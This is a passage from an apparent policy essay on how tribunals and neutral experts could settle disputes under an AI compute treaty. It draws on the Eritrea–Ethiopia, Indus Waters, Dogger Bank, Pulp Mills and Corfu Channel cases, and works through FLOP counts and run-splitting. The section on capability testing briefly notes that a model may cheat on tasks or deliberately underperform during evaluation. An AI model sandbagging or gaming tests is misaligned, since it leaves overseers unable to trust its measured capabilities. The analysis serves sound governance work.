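By August 2003 the surveyors had chosen the pillar sites in the eastern sector. Ethiopia would not let work begin in the other two sectors, and Eritrea would not allow pillars in the east unless work began in those sectors too. Both governments then obstructed the work in other ways. Ethiopia accused Eritrea's liaison officers of being spies, refused survey flights, paid its share of the costs late and asked the UN Security Council for another body to mark the parts it contested. Eritrea grounded the helicopters of the UN peacekeepers who were supposed to assist the surveyors, ordered out the peacekeepers from North America, Europe and Russia, and refused visas to the Commission's staff. The Security Council called fourteen times on the two countries to meet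 their obligations. There were still no pillars in November 2006, when neither country came to a meeting the Commission had invited them to.

The arbitrators then used a method that did not need the parties' cooperation. They worked out the coordinates for every pillar from aerial photographs and computer models of the terrain, then gave the parties a year to agree on putting the pillars up. If they failed, the list of coordinates would itself count as the demarcation. The United Nations had set a precedent in 1993 by demarcating the border between Iraq and Kuwait by coordinates. The year passed without agreement, and the list became binding on 30 November 2007.

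The article *Title, Control, and Closure?* (2008) lists the arbitrators' mandate to both delimit and demarcate the boundary among the unusual features of the case. That mandate let them complete the demarcation on paper. Croatia and Slovenia instead left the demarcation of their land border to a joint commission, which either government can block by not appointing members.

Arab News' *Eritrea Accepts 'Virtual' Border With Ethiopia* (2008) reported that Eritrea accepted what it called the "virtual demarcation" and demanded that Ethiopian troops leave its soil. Ethiopia opposed marking the border by coordinates. The two governments made peace in 2018, but Picard and Yihdego, writing later, still describe demarcation as a serious challenge. They argue against applying the coordinates without qualification because that would ignore what the two states have done since.

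The arbitrators had a precise mandate, a subject that did not change and an accepted decision, so the failure lay with the two governments. A tribunal on compute would face the same risk, and it could gather less evidence without cooperation. An aircraft can photograph a valley without anyone's help on the ground, but a photograph of a data centre shows a roof and some cooling equipment and cannot replace the logs.

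### Counting the operations in one training run

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its first, general stage. Their draft treats all training of a model created before the treaty as post-training. Both limits are much lower than the 10²⁶ FLOP in the invented treaty.

Suppose B has a thousand H100 chips, a widely used type made by the American company Nvidia, and runs them for thirty days. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Chips never reach their full rate in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. The share they do reach is their utilisation. The count is then:

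1,000 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds × utilisation = 2.56 × 10²⁴ × utilisation

At 30 per cent utilisation, the run uses about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal for a new model, but at 50 per cent it uses 1.28 × 10²⁴ and exceeds the limit. It crosses the limit at about 39 per cent. Scher and colleagues describe 50 per cent as realistic but optimistic, so A and B could each choose a believable figure and disagree about whether the run is legal.

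The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions about the same chips and the same month.

| How the run is described | FLOP counted | Limit | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 7.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | No |
| New model, 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 1.28 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| New model, 8-bit, 30% utilisation | 1.54 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Older model, 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 7.7 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Yes |
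| New model, 16-bit, 50% utilisation, in four separate runs | 9.8 × 10²³, then three of just under 10²³ | 10²⁴, then 10²³ | No, unless the tribunal joins the runs |

**Old or new model.** If B started from a model that existed before the treaty, the lower limit applies, and the run exceeds it at any utilisation above about 4 per cent. A and B would therefore argue about where the model came from rather than about utilisation. That is easy to settle if B kept the first saved version, but harder if B copied only some parts of an older model into a new one. The draft does not specify how much B can copy before the new model counts as old.

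**Number format.** Chips can work with shorter numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Under the draft, inspectors count either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit run at 30 per cent utilisation comes to 1.54 × 10²⁴ operations. If the treaty used only the 16-bit equivalent, counting two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, the same run would come to 7.7 × 10²³ and be legal. Many runs mix formats, and at the same utilisation B would exceed the draft's limit once its chips spent about 30 per cent of the time in the 8-bit format.

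B could also reach a lower figure by a different method. Engineers often estimate a run's size from the model instead of the chips, counting six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. But when memory is short, a run may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add a third to the work. An estimate of 7.7 × 10²³ would then correspond to about 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations actually performed. The draft refers to operations "done", which supports the higher figure, though B could reply that repeating a calculation doesn't make a model more capable.

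**Separate runs.** The draft's limits apply to each training run, and its articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding runs together. If B stopped halfway through the month and called the rest a second run, A could answer that the second run was post-training, which has a limit ten times lower. B could avoid this objection by training for 23 days at 50 per cent utilisation, staying just below 10²⁴, and then doing three runs of 56 hours, each just below 10²³. The chips would do the same work as in the illegal run. A might rely on another article, which restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits, but it would then have to prove B's purpose, which a numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

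The draft does offer A an easier case. Parties must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and inspectors must approve it in writing. Even at 30 per cent utilisation, B's chips would pass that figure in less than ten hours, so if B never reported the run, A can prove a breach without knowing whether utilisation was 30 or 50 per cent. Drafters can avoid many disputes about measurement by attaching a duty to a threshold that any serious run would exceed. But this breach is a lesser one, and B may admit to bad paperwork to avoid the main charge.

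### Measuring what a model can do

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, since those are what make a model dangerous. They chose to limit training compute, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A treaty could still restrict a finished model based on its test results, but those results depend heavily on how testers run the tests.

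Suppose a treaty between A and B restricted any model that scored above 80 per cent on a set of puzzles. An evaluator runs the test through a harness, the software that connects a model to a test. B's model scores 60 per cent with a plain harness and 95 per cent with one that helps it manage the information it is working with. Both scores are accurate, so A would cite the higher one to argue that the treaty restricts the model, and B would cite the lower one to argue that it doesn't.

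The plain harness may be fairer for comparing models from different companies. For a treaty about danger, A has a good argument for using the higher score, because it shows what the model can do with suitable tools. B could answer that the tools accounted for part of the score. A tribunal could not settle this by repeating the test, because the parties disagree about whether the treaty restricts a model alone or a model with its tools. A limit on training would not help either, because B can improve the tools around a model without training it.

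The method of scoring can change the result too. Suppose the treaty instead limited the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. If B's model cheated on some of the tasks, an evaluator could count those tasks as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and could arrive at three different lengths. A model that gets round the rules has not done the task as set, but getting round them may take skill. The right choice depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent, so the parties have to choose a method before the test.

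#### Why a failed test proves little

Testers who see a model design a working cyberattack know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that their attempts did not work. They may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, and testers without access to a version that lacks those safeguards can mistake refusal for inability. The model or its developer may also have held back performance on purpose. Even without deliberate underperformance, a tester in the puzzle example who had only the plain harness would put B's model well below the limit and never learn that the model could exceed it.

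If testers fail to find a capability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger when more testers have tried, with better tools and more time, particularly if the accused state gave them full access. But a tribunal could only report which methods the testers tried and what they found, and could not certify that no better method exists.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem with a legal presumption. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no tribunal could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. However, it also lets the technical body pause an approved run that shows "worrisome" capabilities, and B could dispute whether the capabilities were worrisome for as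 long as the pause lasted.

### When the chips are in one state and the user in another

In a boundary case, the location of a place largely decides who is responsible for it, but the location of a data centre is a weaker guide. Suppose the thousand chips are in state B, but a company in state C operates them and rents them to a laboratory in state D, whose engineers work over the internet. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, stored on a server in state E.

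Scher and colleagues describe a similar case in their notes, in which a company in one country has an employee in a second country who remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft forbids parties to fund, host or otherwise assist prohibited research, so that each state is responsible for its part. The article on training has no such list. It bars each party from permitting excessive runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which might describe the operator in C, the laboratory in D or both. B could argue that it hosted the machines but not the entity that conducted the run.

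The evidence would also be scattered, with B holding the power readings, C the rental records, D the code and E the model. A tribunal set up by A and B could not order the other three states to produce anything. It might even have to decline the case. In 1954 the International Court of Justice refused to decide a claim over gold taken from Rome, because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Albania, which had not consented to its jurisdiction.

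An operator can also divide the computation itself between countries. If 500 of the chips were in B and 500 in C, and all worked on one model at 50 per cent utilisation, each country would host about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole run would exceed the limit even though neither country's share did. A remedy that depends on location may also come too late, since the laboratory can copy the weights to another country before anyone switches off the chips. Openly published weights are even harder to recall, and the draft's notes accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that developers have already released.

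### What counting chips can settle

Chips and the buildings and power lines that serve them are physical objects. A few companies dominate production of the most advanced chips, which makes new ones easier to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

 

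Counting the chips also gives an upper bound on the computation they could have done. In thirty days, 380 H100s cannot reach 10²⁴ operations in the 16-bit format even at full speed, and 190 cannot reach it in the 8-bit format. If inspectors find fewer chips than that and trust their count, they can clear B of exceeding the higher limit without asking for any logs. A large number of chips proves less, because B may have used them all month to answer customers' questions.

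Larger chip sites are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable if nobody hides them. They cite a program that used satellite images to find every data centre above that size in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. A site like B's, with a thousand chips, would draw about 1 megawatt and could use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

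How easily a state could hide a prohibited training run therefore depends heavily on the limit the treaty sets. The drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 39 per cent utilisation, a month-long run needs about a thousand H100s to reach 10²⁴, ten thousand to reach 10²⁵ and a million to reach 10²⁷. At the highest limit, no state could easily hide the site, and physical evidence would settle much of what maps settle in a boundary case. But as training methods improve, governments that want to prevent the same capabilities will have to lower the limit, and the prohibition will then cover runs at smaller sites.

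So the objection is sound for questions about how many chips a state has and, at large sites, where they are. But A and B disagree about what the chips computed, and the objection does not apply to that question.

### What still carries over

A technical question for arbitration needs more detail than "where does the border run?" For a training run, A and B should specify the number format, whether repeated operations count, when to treat two runs as one, and what makes a model new. For a capability, they should specify the version of the test, the harness, the time and money allowed, and how to treat cheating. The tribunal can then decide whether the model passed that test, but it is up to the parties to decide whether the test measures the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

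Neutral appointment works whatever the subject, since an outsider can fill any empty seat. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the head of the UN's map-making section served as the Commission's secretary in the Eritrea–Ethiopia case and began by identifying the parts of the border that were not in dispute. A neutral engineer could do the same for A and B. They might agree on the number of chips and the dates, leaving the tribunal to decide utilisation and the origin of the model.

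The Commission's one-year deadline is also worth copying, because it produced a result without the parties' help. A special agreement could require the tribunal to assume a stated utilisation, such as 50 per cent, if B supplies no logs by a set date. B would know this consequence before signing.

Reasoned awards may be more useful in technical disputes than in boundary cases. Two states need their border fixed only once, but they will count FLOP again every time one of them trains a large model. If a tribunal explains why it counted two training runs as one, both states can plan later runs accordingly. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission also applied a rule that a state may be held to another's reading of a treaty if it knows the other is openly acting on that reading and does not object within a reasonable time. This rule would suit repeated declarations. If one state sets out its counting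 method in every report, the other should object to the first report it disagrees with.

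## Giving the technical question to experts

Few judges or arbitrators could work out without help how many FLOP a thousand chips performed in a month. States can bring specialists into a case in several ways. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 goes further than most by letting a single engineer make binding decisions on certain questions. India and Pakistan settled a dispute over one dam this way in 2007. Since 2016 they have disagreed about two other hydroelectric plants, and about whether an engineer or a tribunal should decide the matter.

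### The three steps of the Indus Waters Treaty

*The Indus Waters Treaty* divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India may use the three eastern rivers freely, but Article III requires it to "let flow" the western ones (the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab) to Pakistan, with a few exceptions. One exception covers hydroelectric plants, and an annex limits their design. Pakistan worries that large reservoirs upstream would let India hold back water when farmers need it, or release enough at once to cause a flood.

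Article IX sends a disagreement through up to three steps:

1. A "question" goes to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country, ordinarily a senior engineer. They try to settle it by agreement.
2. If they fail, the question becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can ask for a neutral expert if he thinks the difference falls under one of 23 headings in an annex. One heading covers whether the design of a hydroelectric plant meets the treaty's criteria.
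3. Any other difference becomes a "dispute". The two governments negotiate, and if that fails, either can take the dispute to a Court of Arbitration, a temporary tribunal of up to seven lawyers and engineers.

The neutral expert must be a highly qualified engineer. If the two governments cannot agree on an expert within a month and have not named a third party to choose one, the World Bank, which also signed the treaty, appoints one after consulting both. The expert sets the procedure but must hear both sides, and can deal with financial compensation only if both agree. The World Bank warns that nobody can predict how long the process will take.

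| Body | What it can decide | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Any question, if both commissioners agree | Neither state without its commissioner's agreement |
| Neutral expert | Differences under the 23 headings | Both states and any Court of Arbitration, but only on that particular matter |
| Court of Arbitration | Disputes | Both states, for that dispute |

The treaty is less clear about who classifies a disagreement. One commissioner's opinion is enough to start the expert's procedure. If the other commissioner objects, the expert decides whether the matter is on the list and can send back all or part of the matter. But a Court of Arbitration decides "all questions relating to its competence", so it can classify the matter too. Under Article IX(6), the steps leading to arbitration do not apply to a difference while an expert "is dealing with" it, but the treaty does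 not say what happens if the arbitration began first.

According to a Permanent Court of Arbitration summary, a Court of Arbitration has held that an expert's decision on a matter outside his competence is not final or binding. A state that loses before the expert therefore has a reason to argue that he misclassified the question and had no competence to decide it.

### Baglihar

In 2005 Pakistan asked for a neutral expert on Baglihar, a dam that India was building on the Chenab. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. He gave his decision on 12 February 2007, less than two years after his appointment:

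- The dam rose too far above the highest planned water level, so India had to lower it by 1.5 metres.
- India had planned to store 37.5 million cubic metres of water for short-term use. Pakistan argued for 6.22 million, and Lafitte allowed 32.56 million.
- India had to raise the intakes that feed the turbines by three metres.
- India could keep the gates in the spillway, which Pakistan had opposed.

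Both governments accepted the decision, and each presented it as a success. Conditions favored acceptance. India wanted to finish the dam and could still change the design, and both states had given the engineer their drawings and calculations. Most of the disputed points concerned a height or a volume, so he could choose a figure between the two claims and give each government part of what it wanted.

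Lafitte's reasoning caused more trouble than his figures. He relied on modern engineering practice and accepted that an operator might lower a reservoir to flush out sediment. Pakistan thought this could let India control the flow. It raised the point again in its next case, over a plant on the Kishenganga, a tributary of the Jhelum. In 2013 a Court of Arbitration ruled that India must not lower future reservoirs of this kind below a set level except in an unforeseen emergency. The Court let India divert water for the plant but required it to release at least nine cubic metres per second downstream (Sanan 2025, *The Indus Waters Treaty*).

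The Court left Lafitte's decision on Baglihar in place, because an expert's decision covers only the plant he examined. The Court's own ruling applied to later dams.

### How one quarrel reached two bodies

Pakistan also objected to the designs of the Kishenganga plant and a larger one at Ratle, on the Chenab. It complained about the size of the storage, the position of the intakes and outlets, the spillway gates and, at Ratle, the height of the dam above the water. Lafitte had dealt with the same features at Baglihar.

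Pakistan and India both changed their minds about whether an expert or a court should decide. In 2009 Pakistan called the Kishenganga design questions "of a technical nature" and said it would seek an expert. It asked for one again in July 2015, for both plants. According to Pratap's *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan* (2026), India declined to join in appointing one. Pakistan withdrew the request in February 2016, saying the issues had turned out to be largely legal, and on 19 August it asked for a Court of Arbitration. India then asked the World Bank for a neutral expert on 4 October.

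The design questions had hardly changed, so the governments' reasons were probably strategic. An expert could rule on only two plants, while a court's interpretation might govern every plant India builds on the western rivers. Pakistan's lawyers said openly that they wanted to "set the rules of the game". India had good reason to prefer an engineer, because Lafitte had allowed it most of the storage it wanted at Baglihar.

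The World Bank now had requests to help set up both bodies. It warned both countries that two parallel cases could endanger the treaty, and in December 2016 its president announced a "pause". Pakistan considered the pause a breach of the treaty, which did not provide for one, while India called it a well-considered decision. While neither body could start work, India finished the Kishenganga plant in 2018, which made any change to its design more expensive.

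On 13 October 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as the neutral expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the Court. The Bank declined to say whether either had priority. India refused to appoint its two arbitrators but could not stop the Court from forming, because the president of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States each chose one of the neutral members. The Court started work with five arbitrators instead of seven.

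#### The competence decisions of 2023 and 2025

India took no part in the arbitration, but it had sent the World Bank a letter with six objections. The Court rejected all of them on 6 July 2023. On the main point, it reasoned that Pakistan had withdrawn its request for an expert and that nobody was dealing with the matter when Pakistan asked for arbitration, and that India's later request could not change this. Sanan reports that the Court would have had to give way only if an expert had been appointed first to deal with the same issues. This is a reasonable reading of Article IX, but it gives an advantage to the state that files first.

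Pakistan appeared before Lino and argued that nearly all of India's points lay outside his powers. Lino reached his own decision on 7 January 2025, set out in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025).

Pakistan said that an engineer should decide only technical questions, and that these questions required him to interpret the treaty. Lino replied that the word "technical" does not appear in the list of 23 headings, and that a question only has to be on the list for the expert to decide it. An expert who has to decide whether a dam complies with a rule must be able to interpret that rule, and any other provision he needs in order to understand it. Otherwise he could decide almost nothing, because the design criteria are full of phrases that need interpreting, such as "sound and economical design".

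Pakistan also objected that the same issues would come up at other plants. Lino accepted this but said that his decision would bind the parties only for Kishenganga and Ratle. Pakistan's third objection was that the parties disagreed about what Lafitte and the 2013 Court had decided. Lino answered that if such disagreements removed a question from the expert, each new decision would leave future experts with fewer questions to decide.

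Pakistan asked Lino at least to wait for the Court. He found nothing in the treaty that barred parallel cases, and he saw little to gain from waiting. It was unclear whether the Court's award would settle the points before him, and India would not recognise it. He conceded that a court might be better suited to some of the questions of interpretation.

The Court had already tried to avoid conflicting with Lino by first taking up general questions, such as what India may take into account when it calculates storage, and leaving the design of the two plants for later. In principle, the Court could set the method and Lino could apply it, which would be a sensible division of labour if both states recognised both bodies.

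### "Abeyance" and the decisions of 2025 and 2026

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced the next day that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Its letter to Pakistan also cited population changes, India's need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. Pakistan replied that "abeyance" was not a term of international law and that the treaty remained in force. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) prints both letters. The Court asked both governments how the announcement affected its work, but only Pakistan answered.

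Since then the Court has issued these main decisions:

- **27 June 2025.** India's announcement did not limit the Court's competence.
- **8 August 2025.** The treaty's general rule is that India must let the western rivers flow, so the exceptions for power plants are narrow. Designs must follow the treaty's terms rather than India's preferred "best practices", as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* reported.
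- **15 May 2026.** India must base its storage calculations on realistic plans for the plant.
- **31 August 2026.** The treaty remains fully in force, and India must limit construction at Ratle for the time being.

Latif (2026), a reporter for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, quotes the statement on the last two rulings, both unanimous. In one, the tribunal found that none of India's grounds could justify suspending or ending the treaty. The other bars India from pouring concrete for the dam wall or the intake structure at Ratle above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which is due in July 2027. Without such a limit, India could finish the parts he might tell it to change. The Court had held in 2023 that an expert such as Lino, an engineer, could not grant interim relief, so the tribunal granted it to protect the value of his decision.

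India replied that the rulings would have "no effect" on its projects. It had already begun work in 2025 to increase storage at two plants in Kashmir, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* listed the expert's case as pending in July 2026, with a new timetable dated 6 July. *PCA Press Release* (2026), issued on 31 July, announced a modelling exercise and mentioned an application by Pakistan to disclose documents from the case to the Court. These records contradict the Indian Express's report that the expert's process had also been discontinued after India's announcement.

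India asked for the expert, then declared that the treaty, which gives him his authority, was in abeyance. Better drafting could not have prevented that. But India had already rejected the Court for more than two years before the attack at Pahalgam, arguing that an expert should handle the matter. The unclear rule on classification gave it a legal reason to stay away from the Court.

India's absence also affected the evidence. The Court wanted to see the disputed plants, but India did not arrange a visit, and the arbitrators saw only a Pakistani plant. Lino inspected the Indian sites in 2024. A state may open its facilities to an expert it asked for while keeping out a tribunal it rejects, which is a practical reason to have an expert.

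### Can the technical question be separated from the legal one?

The argument over storage concerns the water a plant may hold back, which the treaty calls "pondage". A plant that runs mostly on the river's natural flow may keep a small pool so that it can produce more electricity when demand is high. The pool may hold at most twice the pondage "required for Firm Power". Firm Power is roughly the power the plant can produce from the river's lowest average flow.

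Take an invented plant on a river that brings 50 cubic metres of water per second in the dry season. If its turbines run day and night, it needs no pool. If they run for twelve hours a day, it must store the water that arrives during the other twelve:

50 cubic metres per second × 12 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 2.16 million cubic metres

If they run for only four hours, it must store twenty hours of flow, or 3.6 million cubic metres. The permitted maximum is twice the result:

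| Hours of operation per day | Flow through the turbines (m³ per second) | Pondage required (million m³) | Permitted maximum (million m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 100 | 2.16 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 300 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The river is the same in every row, but the permitted maximum depends on the operating schedule, and a shorter schedule needs larger turbines. A state that wanted a bigger reservoir could therefore plan for large turbines and short hours to justify it. An engineer can check the multiplication, but whether such a plan is a valid basis for the calculation depends on the treaty.

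The two commissioners were already arguing about this in 2014. India's commissioner proposed Lafitte's method as a guideline for all plants. Pakistan's commissioner objected that Lafitte had taken his definition of "Firm Power" from an American engineering society rather than from the treaty.

The Court ruled on the schedule in May 2026. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must use a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of a plant's turbine capacity and operating hours. The projection must match how the plant will operate, and India must not use it to inflate the storage. India's schedule is presumed acceptable if the plant supplies power when demand peaks and spreads its production over the week as actual demand requires. India can justify a different schedule with data.

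The press release calls this a "technical question", although the answer depends on the treaty's purpose. Lino, an engineer, had spent many pages interpreting treaty clauses. Someone still has to apply the new standard to the 23.86 million cubic metres that India plans to store at Ratle, and an engineer is much better placed than a lawyer to do that.

"Training run" is a similar term, because B can stop a run halfway and call the rest a second one. An expert can establish from the logs when the chips stopped and how many operations they performed before and after, but not whether that is one run or two under the treaty. He could report what engineers usually call a run, but B's engineers might use the word for every job they start, for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

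Technical and legal questions can therefore be separated only in some cases. The separation works for plain observations, such as how many chips were in the building and when they were switched on, and for calculations once somebody has fixed the method. It fails when the parties ask an expert for a total before anyone has decided what a term such as "pondage" or "training run" includes.

For such terms, A and B could have a tribunal first decide what counts as one run and then have the expert count the FLOP. Or they could follow Lino's approach and let the expert interpret the term, but only for the case in hand. Lino's approach is faster and avoids sending the file back and forth, so it suits an isolated dispute about one data centre. A term that will come up again needs a lasting interpretation, which is better left to the tribunal.

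### Other ways to bring in expertise

#### The admirals of the Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to the war with Japan passed British fishing boats at night near the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea. The Russians mistook them for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing two fishermen and sinking a trawler. Britain and Russia came close to war, but agreed instead to a commission of inquiry made up of five admirals, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary.

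The admirals heard witnesses in Paris and reported in February 1905, four months after the shooting. A majority found that no torpedo boats had been among the trawlers and that the Russian admiral had not been justified in opening fire. The Russian member disagreed. The admirals added in their report that the incident did not discredit the military qualities or humanity of the Russian admiral and his men. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

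The case shows that experts can work quickly on a dangerous dispute and can judge blame as well as facts. The agreement had also asked the admirals about responsibility and blame. They answered in naval terms and did not declare a breach of international law, which probably made the report easier for Russia to accept. A and B might ask five engineers whether a run exceeded the limit and whether its operators had taken proper care. But the admirals were judging how a ship's commander had acted at night, which their profession understood well. Engineers have no comparable tradition of judging whether a model is a "weather model" under a treaty.

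#### Special arbitration at sea

Annex VIII of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for a five-member tribunal of specialists to settle disputes about fisheries, the marine environment, scientific research and navigation. International organisations keep lists of experts in each field. Each side appoints two members, preferably from these lists, and they choose the president together. The UN Secretary-General can fill empty seats.

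This tribunal can decide a whole dispute, including questions of law. The parties can also agree to ask it only to find the facts, and its findings are then conclusive between them unless they have agreed otherwise. A and B could use the same arrangement for the FLOP count and argue about the consequences afterwards.

No state is known to have used Annex VIII. One reason is that it applies only if both sides have chosen it. If they have chosen different procedures, the dispute normally goes to ordinary arbitration under Annex VII. Negotiators who want specialists on the tribunal should therefore make specialist arbitration the standard procedure rather than an option. The Indus treaty does so by requiring engineers on its Court of Arbitration. Its current members include Wouter Buytaert, a hydrologist, and Donald Blackmore, who used to manage Australia's largest river system.

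#### Experts appointed by a court

The International Court of Justice consists entirely of lawyers, but Article 50 of its Statute lets it ask any person or organisation for an expert opinion. It used this power in 1949 in the Corfu Channel case, but not in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute about a large Uruguayan mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina.

Argentina told the International Court of Justice that a pulp mill in Uruguay polluted the River Uruguay, which forms part of their border. Both governments submitted scientific reports, which disagreed about where the pollution came from, how the river flowed and what had caused a growth of algae in February 2009. Several of the scientists also spoke in court as members of their government's legal team, so the other side could not cross-examine them as witnesses. The judges criticised this practice and assessed the scientific evidence themselves.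 In April 2010 they held by eleven votes to three that Argentina had not proved a breach of Uruguay's duties to protect the river. They also found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly before building.

In a joint dissent, Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma argued that the Court could not weigh complex scientific evidence on its own and should have appointed experts, whose opinions both sides could have examined and challenged. They also criticised the Court's habit of consulting experts privately, without naming them, because the parties cannot respond to advice they never see. Under the dissenters' approach, the judges would still have interpreted the treaty, decided how the facts fitted its terms and ruled on who had to prove what.

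Their criticism of the Court's method is convincing, though nobody can know whether openly appointed experts would have changed the result. The Court has since used Article 50 more often. It appointed two experts in 2016 to examine a coastline disputed by Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and four in 2020 to help calculate what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Al-Khasawneh now sits on the Indus Court of Arbitration, whose members include a hydrologist.

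When experts only advise, as the scientists did in the Trail Smelter case, the tribunal makes the final decision, so nobody has to settle in advance which questions are technical. But the parties then argue about every expert finding twice, first with the experts and then before the tribunal.

### Who should classify the question?

If the expert's decision is to bind, a treaty needs a rule on which questions he receives. There are three main possibilities.

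| Rule | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both states must agree that a question is for the tribunal or for the expert | Neither state faces a procedure it did not expect | Either state can block the case |
| Each body decides for itself | A case can start without the other state's help | Two bodies may both accept the same question |
| One body decides for both | There is only one case and one classification | The state that distrusts this body may reject the whole procedure |

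A treaty can require both states to agree before a question goes to an expert or a court. India reads the Indus treaty partly in this way. In its view, if the two commissioners do not agree to treat a difference as a dispute, only the expert can turn it into one. Under that reading, Pakistan could still get an expert on its own, but could not go to a court on its own until the expert had sent the question on. If a treaty required agreement for both routes, one state could block a question by saying that it belonged in court when the other state asked for an expert, and with an expert when the other state asked for a court.

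In practice, each body under the Indus treaty now decides for itself whether it can hear a dispute. The Court of Arbitration and the neutral expert, Michel Lino, each gave a careful decision on competence that can be defended from the treaty's text. The result was two cases on overlapping questions, six years after the states had asked for them. This arrangement also favors the state that files first, because the order of the requests may decide which body can proceed.

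A treaty could let one body decide which questions go to the tribunal and which go to an expert. It could send every case to the tribunal and require it to pass listed questions to the expert. It would be quicker to let the expert decide first and make that decision binding on the tribunal. But if the expert wrongly kept a legal question, no one could review that decision until the expert had finished, and the losing state could then challenge the result on the ground that the expert had exceeded the mandate.

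For A and B, sending every case to the tribunal seems the best of these. Lawyers may be tempted to keep too many questions, and a state that wants delay may contest every referral, so the rule needs limits:

1. Either State may submit a disagreement to the Tribunal. No other body may open a separate case about it.
2. Within fourteen days, the Tribunal shall send the Expert every question on the list in Annex 3. Neither State may appeal against this decision.
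3. If the answer depends on a disputed treaty term, the Tribunal shall first decide what the term means. It may ask the Expert for advice.
4. The Expert's measurements and calculations bind both States and the Tribunal, unless he used a method that the Treaty does not allow.

Annex 3 might include the number of chips, the dates of a run, the FLOP count and whether one model came from another. The fourteen-day limit would have to allow for the third paragraph, so the tribunal could send the plain observations at once and the disputed count later. The limit on review in the last paragraph keeps the losing state from arguing the count again. It resembles the limit in the Abyei case, where the tribunal asked only whether the experts had interpreted their mandate reasonably.

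A treaty must also require the appointing authority to act. The World Bank had good reason to fear two parallel cases, but its pause left Pakistan without a decision-maker while India kept building. A treaty could set a deadline for the appointment and name a second authority to take over if the first misses it.

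## Proof when the evidence is secret

The tribunal and its experts need evidence, but both states may have good reasons to withhold it. B's logs and code could reveal trade secrets or military work even if B kept to the treaty. A may want to protect its intelligence sources, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. If B is innocent, it also has to prove that something did not happen. It can account for the chips A knows about, but this does not show that it has no others.

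The International Court of Justice faced similar difficulties in its first case, which concerned mines that nobody admitted laying.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships were sailing north through Albanian waters between Corfu and the mainland when the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine. The Volage struck another while towing her. By Britain's count, the explosions killed 44 people. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines from their moorings.

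*The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (International Court of Justice, 1949) reproduces the special agreement that Britain and Albania signed in March 1948. The two governments asked the Court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions, and whether the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty on the day of the explosions or during the sweep. They did not ask who had laid the mines, and the Court was able to decide the case without ever finding out. A and B could similarly ask a tribunal whether B is responsible for a training run on its territory, without asking it to identify the operator.

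Britain's main argument was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships at the port of Sibenik, and that the ships left around 18 October and came back a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check. It concluded that what Kovacic had seen himself did not prove where the ships had gone, and that the rest of his account came from other people. The Court said that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

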